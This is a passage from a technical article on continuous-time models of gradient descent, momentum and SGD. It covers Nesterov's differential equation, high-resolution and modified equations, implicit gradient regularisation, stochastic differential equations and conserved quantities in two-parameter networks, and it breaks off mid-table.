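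They checked this on a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, trained on the 60,000 MNIST images with batches of 200 and β = 0.9. The table gives the final training error. Gradient descent used the step size η/(1 − β) = 10η to match the flow time of the momentum runs.

| η | Gradient descent, step 10η | Heavy ball | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no result | 3.68 | 3.28 |
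| 1/2 | 4.39 | 4.02 | 3.72 |
| 1/4 | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.46 |
| 1/64 | 10.65 | 10.68 | 10.68 |

At a step size of η = 1/64, momentum and gradient descent are nearly indistinguishable. Momentum helps only at large step sizes, and it still works at η = 1, where gradient descent presumably diverged. Kovachki and Stuart suggest that momentum succeeds in practice because it is a more stable discretisation of gradient flow than forward Euler.

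They also derive an equation with an acceleration term, which for heavy ball is

½(1 + β)η x″ + (1 − β)x′ = −∇f(x)

This equation describes a ball of mass ½(1 + β)η rolling with friction 1 − β. The equation's error bound is also of order η, no better than that of the faster gradient flow, but it reproduces the oscillations at the start of a run. Because the mass is proportional to η, Kovachki and Stuart consider the popular picture of a heavy rolling ball misleading when β is fixed.

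### Momentum tending to one: a second-order equation

The rolling ball keeps its mass if β approaches 1 as the step shrinks. Rearranging the heavy-ball update and dividing by η gives

(x_{k+1} − 2x_k + x_{k−1})/η + ((1 − β)/√η)·(x_k − x_{k−1})/√η + ∇f(x_k) = 0

Now let each step last √η instead of η, so that t = k√η. The first quotient tends to x″ and the second to x′. If (1 − β)/√η tends to a number c, the limit is

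x″ + cx′ + ∇f(x) = 0

If β stays fixed, c grows without bound as η → 0, friction overwhelms the acceleration, and the motion turns back into gradient flow. With Nesterov's choice for convex losses, β = k/(k + 3), the quantity 1 − β is about 3/k = 3√η/t, so the friction is 3/t:

x″ + (3/t)x′ + ∇f(x) = 0, with x(0) = x_0 and x′(0) = 0

Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, derived this equation and proved that Nesterov's iterates converge to its solution on every fixed time interval. They also gave a short proof that the loss falls like 1/t². Let

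E(t) = t²(f(x) − f*) + 2‖x + ½tx′ − x*‖²

When E is differentiated, the equation allows 3x′/2 + ½tx″ to be replaced by −½t∇f(x), and the terms containing x′ cancel. What remains is

dE/dt = 2t(f(x) − f* − ∇f(x)·(x − x*))

which convexity makes zero or negative. So E never exceeds its starting value of 2‖x_0 − x*‖², and therefore

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ 2‖x_0 − x*‖²/t²

Substituting t = k√η gives 2‖x_0 − x*‖²/(ηk²), almost exactly Nesterov's bound for the algorithm. The constant 2 is the best possible, because for f(x) = x the solution is x_0 − t²/8 until it reaches 0, and t²f(x(t)) peaks at 2x_0².

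Su and colleagues also explain why the friction is 3/t. With friction r/t, the 1/t² guarantee holds for r ≥ 3 and fails for smaller r, even on ½x² when r = 1. Friction is high early on, so the motion is smooth. As friction fades, the path repeatedly overshoots the minimum, which is why Nesterov's method often raises the loss for a while. On a strongly convex quadratic, the fading friction slows convergence to a rate of 1/t³, where constant friction would give an exponential rate. Su and colleagues propose restarting the method with zero velocity from time to time, and they prove that a version of this converges exponentially on every strongly convex loss.

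### Why the simplest equation cannot tell heavy ball from Nesterov

For strongly convex losses, Nesterov's momentum is β = (1 − √(μη))/(1 + √(μη)). Then (1 − β)/√η tends to 2√μ, and the limit is

x″ + 2√μ x′ + ∇f(x) = 0

Heavy ball with the same β has this limit too, but the methods behave very differently. *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* (Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2023) proves that no choice of η and β gives heavy ball an accelerated rate on all smooth strongly convex losses. Any tuning that is accelerated on quadratics fails on some other loss, where the iterates cycle through a finite set of points. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (2026) proves that this failure occurs even for functions of a single variable.

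The limit hides the difference because it discards the extra term in Nesterov's update. Shi, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Acceleration Phenomenon via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, call this term the gradient correction. Since consecutive points are √η x′ apart, it is approximately

ηβ(∇f(y_k) − ∇f(y_{k−1})) ≈ η^{3/2}Hx′

The other terms are of order η, so after division by η the correction is of order √η and disappears in the limit. Shi and colleagues keep all terms of order √η and get separate, "high-resolution" equations for the two methods:

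Heavy ball: x″ + 2√μ x′ + (1 + √(μη))∇f(x) = 0
Nesterov: x″ + (2√μ + √η H)x′ + (1 + √(μη))∇f(x) = 0

In a direction of curvature λ, Nesterov's method has friction 2√μ + √η λ, while heavy ball has 2√μ in every direction. If μ = 1, λ_max = 10,000 and η = 1/λ_max, the friction along the steepest direction is 2 for heavy ball and 102 for Nesterov's method, so oscillations die out like e^{−t} and e^{−51t} respectively. When Shi and colleagues ran both methods on the loss 0.005x² + y², heavy ball oscillated throughout the run, while the loss under Nesterov's method fell steadily after about 50 steps.

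Although the Hessian appears in Nesterov's equation, the algorithm never computes it. Vaquero, Mestres and Cortés (2020), in *Resource-Aware Discretization of Accelerated Optimization Flows*, obtain an equivalent equation, up to terms of order η, in which the gradient is taken slightly ahead of x, at about x + √η x′. To first order, ∇f(x + √η x′) equals ∇f(x) + √η Hx′, so the extra friction, √η Hx′, comes from computing the gradient after the momentum move. Where the loss curves steeply upwards, the gradient ahead is larger and the method slows down early.

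### Deriving the equations from a Lagrangian

In mechanics, equations of motion follow from a Lagrangian, usually kinetic minus potential energy. The path taken is one along which small changes leave the Lagrangian's integral over time, the action, unchanged to first order. This gives the Euler–Lagrange equation, which equates the time derivative of ∂ℒ/∂v with ∂ℒ/∂x, where v is the velocity. For

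ℒ(x, v, t) = t³(½‖v‖² − f(x))

it reads d(t³x′)/dt = −t³∇f(x). Carrying out the derivative and dividing by t³ gives Su, Boyd and Candès's equation. The friction comes from the growing weight t³.

Wibisono and Wilson generalised this construction in 2015, and developed it further with Michael Jordan in 2016. Their Bregman Lagrangian replaces the kinetic energy with a Bregman divergence D, the measure of distance behind mirror descent:

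ℒ(x, v, t) = e^{a+g}(D(x + e^{−a}v, x) − e^b f(x))

Here a, b and g are functions of time. If g′ = e^a and b′ ≤ e^a, then for every convex f the loss gap along the resulting path falls at least as fast as e^{−b}. Accelerated mirror descent and an accelerated form of Newton's method correspond to members of this family.

The family is closed under speeding up time. If x(t) solves the equation with friction 3/t, then x(t²) solves

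x″ + (5/t)x′ + 4t²∇f(x) = 0

and its loss falls like 1/t⁴. By such rescaling, as *Practical Perspectives on Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2022) notes, the family reaches a rate of 1/t^p for every p, but Wibisono and Wilson's algorithms that match the faster rates use higher derivatives of f and need stronger smoothness assumptions.

Another limit of the framework is that its paths make the action stationary but need not minimise it. *Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method* (2021) shows that accelerated paths minimise it only locally. The original Lagrangian also covers both heavy ball and Nesterov's method but does not distinguish between them. For strongly convex losses, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Momentum Methods in Optimization* (2016) adds a second Lagrangian that damps the kinetic energy differently. *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual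 Methods* (2026) extends the approach to derive accelerated flows for problems with linear constraints, including problems over probability distributions.

### How a discretisation loses the acceleration

Apply forward Euler with time step s to x″ + 2√μ x′ + ∇f(x) = 0 on a quadratic. In a direction of curvature λ > μ, the solutions are combinations of e^{rt} with r = −√μ ± i√(λ − μ), and forward Euler multiplies each by 1 + sr. The squared size of this factor is

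(1 − s√μ)² + s²(λ − μ) = 1 − 2s√μ + s²λ

which is below 1 only if s < 2√μ/λ. The equation needs a time of 1/√μ to shrink the error by a factor of e, so forward Euler needs at least κ/2 steps for it. At κ = 10,000 that is 5,000 steps, as many as gradient descent needs near its own stability limit.

The symplectic, or semi-implicit, Euler scheme updates the velocity first and then moves with the new velocity:

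v_{k+1} = v_k − s(2√μ v_k + ∇f(x_k))
x_{k+1} = x_k + sv_{k+1}

Eliminating v gives the heavy-ball method with η = s² and β = 1 − 2s√μ. On a quadratic, this scheme is stable for s up to nearly 2/√λ_max, about √κ times the limit for forward Euler, though both use one gradient per step. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Nesterov Acceleration* (2019) derives Nesterov's method by applying the same scheme to an equation in which the gradient is evaluated ahead of x.

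On non-quadratic losses, the choice of equation matters as well. *Acceleration via Symplectic Discretization of High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Shi, Su and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence bounds for three schemes on the two high-resolution equations. The table converts these bounds into the number of steps needed to shrink the guaranteed loss gap by a factor of e at κ = 10,000.

| Scheme | Heavy-ball equation | Nesterov equation |
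|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 480,000 | 800,000 |
| Symplectic Euler | 160,000 | 900 |
| Backward Euler | 400 | 400 |

Backward Euler keeps the acceleration for both equations but has to solve a nonlinear equation at every step. Symplectic Euler keeps it only for the equation with the gradient correction. The bound for forward Euler on Nesterov's equation looks loose. On a quadratic, that scheme is stable for η up to 2/λ_max and multiplies the slowest component by about 1 − √(μη) per step, which is an accelerated rate.

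Vaquero and colleagues call it an open question how to discretise these flows in general without losing the rate. Their own method varies the step size. They track a function like E, which is known to decrease at a certain rate along solutions of the equation, and end each step before the function would stop decreasing at that rate.

### Which limit describes a real run

The limiting equation of momentum depends on which quantities stay fixed as η goes to zero.

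| What stays fixed | Time per step | Limiting equation |
|---|---|---|
| β | η/(1 − β) | x′ + ∇f(x) = 0 |
| (1 − β)/√η = 2√μ | √η | x″ + 2√μ x′ + ∇f(x) = 0 |
| The schedule β = k/(k + 3) | √η | x″ + (3/t)x′ + ∇f(x) = 0 |

In a real run η does not go to zero, and one can ask how large the error of the first equation is. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*, answer this for heavy ball with fixed β. Comparing a single step with the flow, as one does for gradient descent, is unreliable here because each step depends on all earlier ones. They therefore build an equation that changes from step to step. Its leading term is −(1 − β^{k+1})∇f/(1 − β), which reflects the gradual build-up of momentum. At β = 0.9 it takes 22 steps to reach 90 per cent of full speed. Further terms, which they compute recursively, reduce the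 error to any chosen power of η. After the build-up, the equation with its first correction is

dx/dt = −∇f(x)/(1 − β) − η(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)³)·H∇f(x)

When β = 0, the corrected equation becomes the corrected equation for gradient descent. At β = 0.9, the correction is 19 times as large as for gradient descent with the same flow time per step. On a quadratic with this β and ηλ = 0.0005, each heavy-ball step eventually multiplies the error by 0.99475, compared with 0.99501 for the uncorrected equation and 0.99478 for the corrected one.

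The correction also changes where the iterates end up. Without it, heavy ball and gradient descent would follow the same curve at different speeds, but Lyu and colleagues show a run in which the two reach different points. They use the corrected equation to study this difference in diagonal linear networks, simple models in which each coefficient is a product of trainable parameters.

In a direction of curvature λ, the first correction is ηλ(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)²) times the size of the main term. With Nesterov's constants this ratio is about λ/(4μ), so it is at least a quarter in every direction and about 2,500 in the steepest one when κ = 10,000. No expansion around gradient flow is useful with these constants, and the second-order equations describe the method better.

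Both descriptions can also apply to a single run. On a quadratic, heavy ball decays smoothly in directions with ηλ < (1 − √β)² and oscillates in steeper ones. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the boundary is at a curvature of 0.26. Well below it, the iterates follow gradient flow at ten times the speed. Above it, they swing across the minimum like a damped spring, and the swings shrink by about 5 per cent per step at any curvature up to 380, where the method becomes unstable.

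## Corrected differential equations for a finite step

The corrected equation for heavy ball is an example of backward error analysis, which takes a scheme's iterates as given and looks for a differential equation whose solution passes through them, or nearly does. Numerical analysts call that equation the modified equation. The usual way to judge a scheme is to measure how far its iterates stray from the solution of the original differential equation.

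### The loss that gradient descent follows

Try an equation of the form

dx/dt = −∇f(x) + ηc(x)

with an unknown correction c. To leading order its solution accelerates at H∇f, as gradient flow does. Starting from x_k, it therefore reaches, after a time η,

x_k − η∇f + η²(c + ½H∇f) + terms of order η³

A gradient descent step lands at x_k − η∇f. The two agree up to order η² if c = −½H∇f. Since the gradient of ‖∇f‖² is 2H∇f, this correction is itself a gradient, and the modified equation is gradient flow on a slightly different loss:

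dx/dt = −∇f̃(x), with f̃ = f + (η/4)‖∇f‖²

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied this standard calculation to neural networks. Barrett and Dherin call the extra term implicit because nobody adds it to the loss, and a regulariser because it penalises large gradients. The correction reduces the local error from order η² to η³, and the global error from order η to η². On ½x², starting from 1 with η = 0.1, gradient descent reaches 0.3487 after one unit of time, the corrected flow 0.3499 and the original flow 0.3679.

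For backward Euler, expanding the gradient at the next point puts the step at x_k − η∇f + η²H∇f. Now c must equal +½H∇f, and the scheme follows the flow of

f − (η/4)‖∇f‖²

The correction has the opposite sign for backward Euler because a backward Euler step taken in reverse is a forward Euler step of size −η. Second-order schemes such as Heun's method have no first-order correction in η.

The same term also measures how far gradient descent is from being reversible. If we take a step from x_k and then try to undo it by moving up the gradient at the new point, we miss x_k by about η²H∇f, which is 2η times the gradient of (η/4)‖∇f‖². In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove that two other measures of irreversibility, from statistical physics, lead to the same expression for small η. In their simulations, all four quantities agree at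 small step sizes and differ more as the step size grows.

### A check on a quadratic

On f(x) = ½λx², gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step. A flow that passes through every iterate must decay like e^{−rt} with e^{−rη} = 1 − ηλ, so its rate is

r = −ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ(1 + ½ηλ + ⅓(ηλ)² + …)

For gradient descent, the corrected loss is ½λ(1 + ½ηλ)x². Gradient flow on this loss has the decay rate λ(1 + ½ηλ), which matches the first two terms of the exact rate's expansion in η. For backward Euler, the exact rate is ln(1 + ηλ)/η and the corrected equation gives λ(1 − ½ηλ). The table lists the rates as multiples of λ, the rate of gradient flow on the original loss.

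| ηλ | Gradient descent, exact | Gradient descent, corrected | Backward Euler, exact | Backward Euler, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.054 | 1.05 | 0.953 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 1.25 | 0.811 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.558 | 1.45 | 0.713 | 0.55 |

At ηλ = 0.5 the correction accounts for about two thirds of the difference between gradient descent and the flow, and at 0.9 for less than a third. For backward Euler, the corrected loss curves downwards when ηλ exceeds 2, so its flow moves away from the minimum, while backward Euler itself still converges.

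Adding more terms helps only up to a point, because the series of corrections usually diverges. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the next correction to the velocity as −η²(⅓H²∇f + (1/12)∇fᵀ(∇³f)∇f), where ∇³f holds the third derivatives. Barrett and Dherin cite a 1997 theorem by Hairer and Lubich for step sizes η below a constant times R/M, where M bounds the gradient within a distance R of the start. For these step sizes, the series can be cut off at a point where the remaining error is exponentially small. Barrett and Dherin did not calculate the range of step sizes in which the first correction alone is the best choice.

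### Which minimum the iterates reach

The gradient of the corrected loss is (I + ½ηH)∇f, which is zero wherever ∇f is zero. Every minimum of f is therefore also a minimum of the corrected loss, and Barrett and Dherin stress that the correction does not help gradient descent escape one. If the minima are isolated points, the correction usually changes only the path and speed of descent. But a network with more parameters than it needs typically has curves or surfaces of minima, where a different path can end at a different minimum.

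Their example has two parameters. In its simplest form the loss is f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², with minima all along the hyperbola ab = 1. Here ‖∇f‖² = 2(a² + b²)f, so

f̃ = f·(1 + ½η(a² + b²))

The curvature across the hyperbola at a minimum is a² + b², so the penalty favours flatter minima, which lie nearer the origin. Starting from (2, 1), gradient flow ends at a minimum of curvature 3.606, gradient descent with η = 0.1 at 3.570, and the corrected flow at 3.583. The correction reproduces the direction of gradient descent's shift from gradient flow and a little under two thirds of its size.

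To look for this effect in real networks, Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, with widths from 50 to 1,600 units and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5, and compared them when each reached its best test accuracy. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients, a gentler slope of the loss around the final point, and better test accuracy. They also kept more of their accuracy when random noise disturbed the weights. A residual network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern for gradients and accuracy.

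These comparisons cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because a larger step changes much else about a run. As a control, Barrett and Dherin added a multiple of ‖∇f‖² to the loss, and the residual network's test accuracy rose by more than 12 per cent.

### A direct test, and a confounder

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) tested the corrected equation in an appendix to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a smooth convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01, and ran the original and corrected flows from the same point. While the sharpness stayed below 2/η, the original flow was close to gradient descent and the corrected flow was visibly closer. Once the sharpness reached 2/η and the iterates began to oscillate, both flows became poor approximations of gradient descent. Most of the gap between gradient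 descent and gradient flow arose in this later phase, so Cohen and colleagues left the penalty out of the central flow, their own equation for the averaged path.

They also point out a flaw in experiments that add the penalty explicitly. Gradient descent on f + (τ/4)‖∇f‖² multiplies the error on a quadratic by 1 − ηλ − ½ητλ², and this becomes unstable at a curvature of

(√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

which is lower than 2/η. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the limit drops from 200 to 78. In their run with these values the sharpness levelled off at about 78. An explicit penalty therefore forces the network into flatter regions through the stability limit, an effect that the corrected flow does not contain. They suspect that this accounts for reports of better test accuracy, and predict that a careful simulation of the corrected flow would show no such gain. They did not run that experiment, but the confounder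 is real, and Barrett and Dherin's control does not exclude it.

The correction may matter more for other optimisers. It is much stronger with heavy-ball momentum, and for Adam it usually has the opposite sign. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, show that full-batch Adam at small η moves each parameter at nearly constant speed against the sign of its gradient, and that the next-order correction replaces f in the numerator by

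f + (η/2)·((1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂))·‖∇f‖₁

Here ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, and β₂ controls Adam's running average of squared gradients. With the common values β = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980, so the term penalises small gradients. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, test accuracy was lower when this effect was stronger. They offer this as a partial explanation of why adaptive methods sometimes do worse than gradient descent on new data. At a step size of 0.001, the coefficient of ‖∇f‖₁ is about −1, so the correction is not guaranteed to be small.

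### When the iterates jump over the minimum

On a quadratic with ηλ between 1 and 2, gradient descent jumps back and forth across the minimum, which gradient flow cannot cross. No other real one-dimensional differential equation dx/dt = v(x) with unique solutions can reproduce these jumps, because the minimum is a fixed point of gradient descent and so must be a stationary point of any flow that matches it. The formula for the exact rate also fails, because 1 − ηλ is negative and has no real logarithm. The series for the rate diverges, and every truncation of it predicts smooth convergence, even when λ is above 2/η and gradient descent diverges.

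Rosca and colleagues avoid the obstacle by letting x take complex values. Their principal flow is

dx/dt = Σ_i (ln(1 − ηλ_i)/(ηλ_i))·(∇f·u_i)u_i

where u_i are the unit eigenvectors of the Hessian and λ_i its eigenvalues. For a negative argument the logarithm is ln(ηλ − 1) + iπ, where i without a subscript is the imaginary unit. On ½λx² with ηλ > 1 the solution is

x(t) = (ηλ − 1)^{t/η}·(cos(πt/η) + i sin(πt/η))·x(0)

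At whole steps, t = kη, the sine is zero and the cosine is 1 or −1, so the solution is real and equals the gradient descent iterate. Between steps, it moves around the minimum through the complex plane. With λ = 20 and η = 0.09, it goes from 1 to −0.8 in one step, passing through 0.89i halfway.

This flow matches gradient descent exactly on every quadratic. Components with ηλ < 1 decay along the real line, those with ηλ between 1 and 2 spiral inwards, and those with ηλ above 2 spiral outwards. Unlike the earlier flows, it can diverge from a minimum that is too sharp for the step size.

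On other losses, the principal flow omits all terms that involve third or higher derivatives. Rosca and colleagues found that on a small network it stayed closer to gradient descent over a few steps than any of the other flows. Over longer runs with sharpness above 2/η, its error built up. They say this is because the true iterates are always real, while nothing forces the flow back to real values after each step. On Rosenbrock's banana-shaped test function, the flow tracked gradient descent for many steps when the sharpness was near 2/η, but failed to when the sharpness was far above that. With the omitted third-derivative term added, it again followed the general course of gradient descent. Simulating the flow also requires repeatedly computing all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Cohen and colleagues report that it cannot follow the long-run path of a network that oscillates during training.

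### Minibatch noise in the small-step limit

Suppose that the batch gradient in stochastic gradient descent has variance s² around ∇f and that each batch is an independent random draw. Each step then adds noise of variance η²s². Covering a flow time T takes T/η steps, so the total variance in a flat direction is about Tηs². This goes to zero with η because shorter steps average over more batches in the same flow time, and the limit is again gradient flow on the full loss.

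Convergence to that limit is slow because the typical random error shrinks only like √η. With T = 1, s = 1 and η = 0.01, this error is 0.1, whereas noiseless gradient descent on ½x² has an error of 0.0018.

### The correction for shuffled batches

In practice people usually shuffle the data and go through every example once per epoch, so the batches are not independent. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend backward error analysis to this case. Let f be the average of m batch losses f_1, …, f_m with Hessians H_j. Expanding every gradient around the starting point x_0 gives the position after one epoch:

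x_m ≈ x_0 − η Σ_j ∇f_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{i<j} H_j∇f_i

The single sum is m∇f in any order, so to first order in η an epoch ends with no noise at all. Only the double sum depends on the order. Every order has a reverse, so averaging over all orders turns the double sum into

½ Σ_{i≠j} H_j∇f_i = ½(m²H∇f − Σ_j H_j∇f_j)

Gradient flow over a time mη already contains the part ½m²η²H∇f. The correction has to produce the rest, and this gives the modified loss

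f̃ = f + (η/4m) Σ_j ‖∇f_j‖²

In the two-example problem, with losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², shuffling removes most of the noise. With η = 0.1, a shuffled epoch that starts at 0 ends at 0.01 or −0.01, depending on the order. After two independent draws, the root-mean-square distance from 0 is 0.13.

The penalty now acts on each batch gradient. It is the sum of (η/4)‖∇f‖², as for gradient descent, and η/4 times the average squared deviation of the batch gradients from ∇f. The deviations can be nonzero at a minimum of f, so the correction can move the minimum, unless one setting of the parameters fits every example. For small batches of B examples, the deviation term is proportional to η/B. Smith and colleagues use this to explain the rule of thumb that doubling both the batch size and the step size leaves test accuracy unchanged.

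A small wide residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. With the ordinary loss, the best step size for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶, 16 times the best one for training accuracy. With the penalty added explicitly at strength 2⁻⁶, a step size of 2⁻⁸ was best for both. At a small step size of 2⁻⁹, the best penalty strength was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best step size for test accuracy without the penalty.

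The match is striking, but the confounder of Cohen and colleagues also applies here. By their formula, this penalty lowers the stability limit from 1,024 to 304 at a step of 2⁻⁹. The theory is also far outside its range, because it requires the flow time of a whole epoch, mη, to be small, while 50,000 images in batches of 32 at a step of 2⁻⁶ cover about 24 units. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme. The theory also describes only the average over shuffles, not single runs.

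### Stochastic differential equations

A popular alternative puts the noise into the equation:

dX = −∇f(X) dt + √η Σ(X)^{1/2} dW

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the batch gradient and W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Over a time η, the random term adds covariance η²Σ, the same as one step of stochastic gradient descent. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) emphasises that the step size appears in this equation but not in gradient flow.

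The equation approximates averages over runs, not individual runs. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) gives the usual criterion. An equation is a weak approximation of order α if, up to a fixed time T, the expected values of any suitable function g under the iterates and under the equation differ by at most a constant times η^α. For smooth g, gradient flow without noise already meets this criterion with α = 1, because the noise changes these expected values only by an amount of order η. A second-order approximation must also model the noise correctly, and its drift is the negative gradient of f + (η/4)‖∇f‖².

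This criterion, like the convergence theorems for gradient descent, does not cover a long run at a fixed η. In the two-example problem with random draws, the equation is dX = −X dt + √η dW. Its solution has long-run variance η/2, but the iterates have long-run variance η/(2 − η).

| Step size η | Variance, stochastic gradient descent | Variance, stochastic differential equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
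| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | diverges | 1.25 |

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) identifies a range of step sizes, between 1/λ and 2/λ, where the algorithm still settles but the continuous description no longer holds. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) shows that neither gradient flow nor the usual second-order equation gives the correct step-size limit, even on a one-dimensional quadratic without noise. Many equations are first-order approximations, so the paper proposes another whose limit matches that of gradient descent.

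Stochastic differential equations have nevertheless been accurate in many tests. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) lists work in which they closely track the optimisers they model on networks from fully connected ones to vision transformers, but notes that they can fail at large step sizes.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the noise in the stochastic differential equation explains the good test accuracy of small batches. They took n short steps on each batch instead of one long one. For independent batches and small steps, this variant has the same stochastic differential equation as the ordinary algorithm, so the two should perform alike if the equation is a good model. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent at n = 1 to 88.8 per cent at n = 16, although the second run computed 16 times as many gradients.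 This is evidence that the noise level alone does not explain the accuracy. The result is consistent with the modified loss, whose penalty is n times weaker for this variant, but the ordinary algorithm may also gain from oscillations that neither theory includes.

### Equations for the mean and the spread

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, keep the finite step in the noise itself. Imagine many runs from the same start, with independent batches. On a quadratic with curvature λ, the variance C of x across the runs obeys

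C_{k+1} = (1 − ηλ)²C_k + η²s²

Subtracting C_k and dividing by η gives

(C_{k+1} − C_k)/η = −2λC_k + ηλ²C_k + ηs²

The stochastic differential equation includes the terms −2λC and ηs² but omits ηλ²C, the term that makes the variance grow once ηλ exceeds 2. Schmid and Murray keep this term and replace the quotient on the left with C′ + ½ηC″, the first two terms of its Taylor expansion. Setting both derivatives to zero gives C = ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), the exact long-run variance at any stable step size.

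On a general loss, the mean m of the runs and their covariance matrix C influence each other. The mean obeys

m′ + ½ηm″ = −∇[f(m) + ½ tr(C H(m))]

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the gradient treats C as constant. The extra term is the additional loss that the runs incur, on average, by being spread out in a curved valley, and it pushes the mean towards lower curvature. Without any spread, substituting m″ ≈ H∇f recovers the correction −½ηH∇f of gradient descent. With full batches, the equations also contain the central flow as a limiting case.

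Variation in curvature between batches lowers the stability limit. If the curvature of single examples has mean λ and variance κλ², a batch of B examples multiplies the variance by 1 − 2ηλ + η²λ²(1 + κ/B) on average. This is below 1 only if

λ < 2/(η(1 + κ/B))

For κ = 8 and B = 32, the limit is 1.6/η. Above this limit the variance diverges, though typical runs can stay bounded somewhat longer.

Schmid and Murray compared the equations with 800 runs of a two-layer linear network with eight parameters. For large steps and small batches, the equations predicted the average loss curve much better than gradient flow did. Schmid and Murray also trained 256 copies of a small nonlinear network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. All copies started from the same point partway through training and ran for 200 steps. The predicted mean matched the measured mean to within sampling error, and leaving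 out the covariance made the prediction worse. At low and moderate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10 per cent of the measured variance.

The equations describe the runs only by their mean and covariance, as if their distribution were Gaussian, so they fail when a few runs stray far from the rest. Very small batches produced such outliers in both networks. The covariance matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so none of the networks had more than a few thousand parameters.

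## What gradient flow conserves in neural networks, and what a finite step changes

Corrected equations describe gradient descent more closely, but theorists can often solve plain gradient flow at least partly by hand. For example, *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) derives explicit loss curves for large models that factorise tensors. Many such solutions rely on conserved quantities, which are functions of the parameters that stay constant along the flow. Finite steps change these quantities slowly, and over a long run this can lead gradient descent to a different minimum than gradient flow.

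### The product of two parameters

Take f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² and write r = ab − 1. The gradient is (rb, ra), so the flow is

da/dt = −rb, db/dt = −ra

Then Q = a² − b² is conserved, because it changes at the rate −2rab + 2rab = 0. The flow stays on the hyperbola a² − b² = Q, and each branch of this hyperbola meets the curve of minima ab = 1 at just one point. The starting point therefore determines which minimum the flow reaches, except that a start with a = −b leads to the saddle at the origin.

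The sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². Since (a² + b²)² = Q² + 4(ab)², the sharpness is √(Q² + 4) at the minimum the flow reaches. Its smallest value is 2, when Q = 0.

The conservation law also removes one of the two unknowns. The product z = ab obeys

dz/dt = −(a² + b²)(z − 1) = −√(Q² + 4z²)·(z − 1)

so z moves towards 1 without any reference to a and b separately. If the loss is another function of ab, its derivative replaces z − 1 and the square root stays the same. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, study when such a reduction is possible in larger networks. Where it works, the network and the starting point fix the factor in front, and the data enter only through the derivative of the loss.

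A gradient descent step goes to (a − ηrb, b − ηra). When we square both coordinates and subtract, the terms in η cancel, leaving

Q_{k+1} = (1 − η²r_k²)Q_k

Backward Euler satisfies the same relation in reverse:

Q_{k+1} = Q_k/(1 − η²r_{k+1}²)

When η|r| < 1, gradient descent shrinks the imbalance between a and b, while backward Euler enlarges it. The hyperbola bends away from the origin, so a gradient descent step along its tangent lands on the side facing the origin, where the imbalance is smaller. The table adds backward Euler and the final imbalance to the earlier comparison of runs from (2, 1) with η = 0.1.

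| Method | Final a² − b² | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.958 | 3.570 |
| Gradient flow | 3 | 3.606 |
| Backward Euler | 3.028 | 3.629 |

For small η, the total drift in Q is proportional to η, because each step changes Q by a relative amount η²r² and the number of steps before r vanishes grows like 1/η. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, prove that if η is below both 1/(2|r_0|) and 2/√((a_0² + b_0²)² + 4), gradient descent converges at a linear rate and Q ends smaller than it started but not at zero. They also find a trade-off between fast convergence and a small final Q. Slow convergence gives the factors 1 − η²r² more time to shrink Q, and a smaller Q lets the iterates come closer to the saddle, where progress is slow.

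### A minimum that gradient descent cannot reach

From (4, 0), where Q = 16, the flow ends at (4.008, 0.250) with a sharpness of √260 ≈ 16.1. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 cannot settle there, because this sharpness exceeds its stability threshold of 2/η = 10. The last column of the table gives √(Q² + 4), the sharpness of the minimum that the flow would reach from the current iterate.

| Step | (a, b) | Loss | a² − b² | Sharpness of the flow's minimum |
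|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | 0.5 | 16 | 16.1 |
| 1 | (4, 0.8) | 2.4 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
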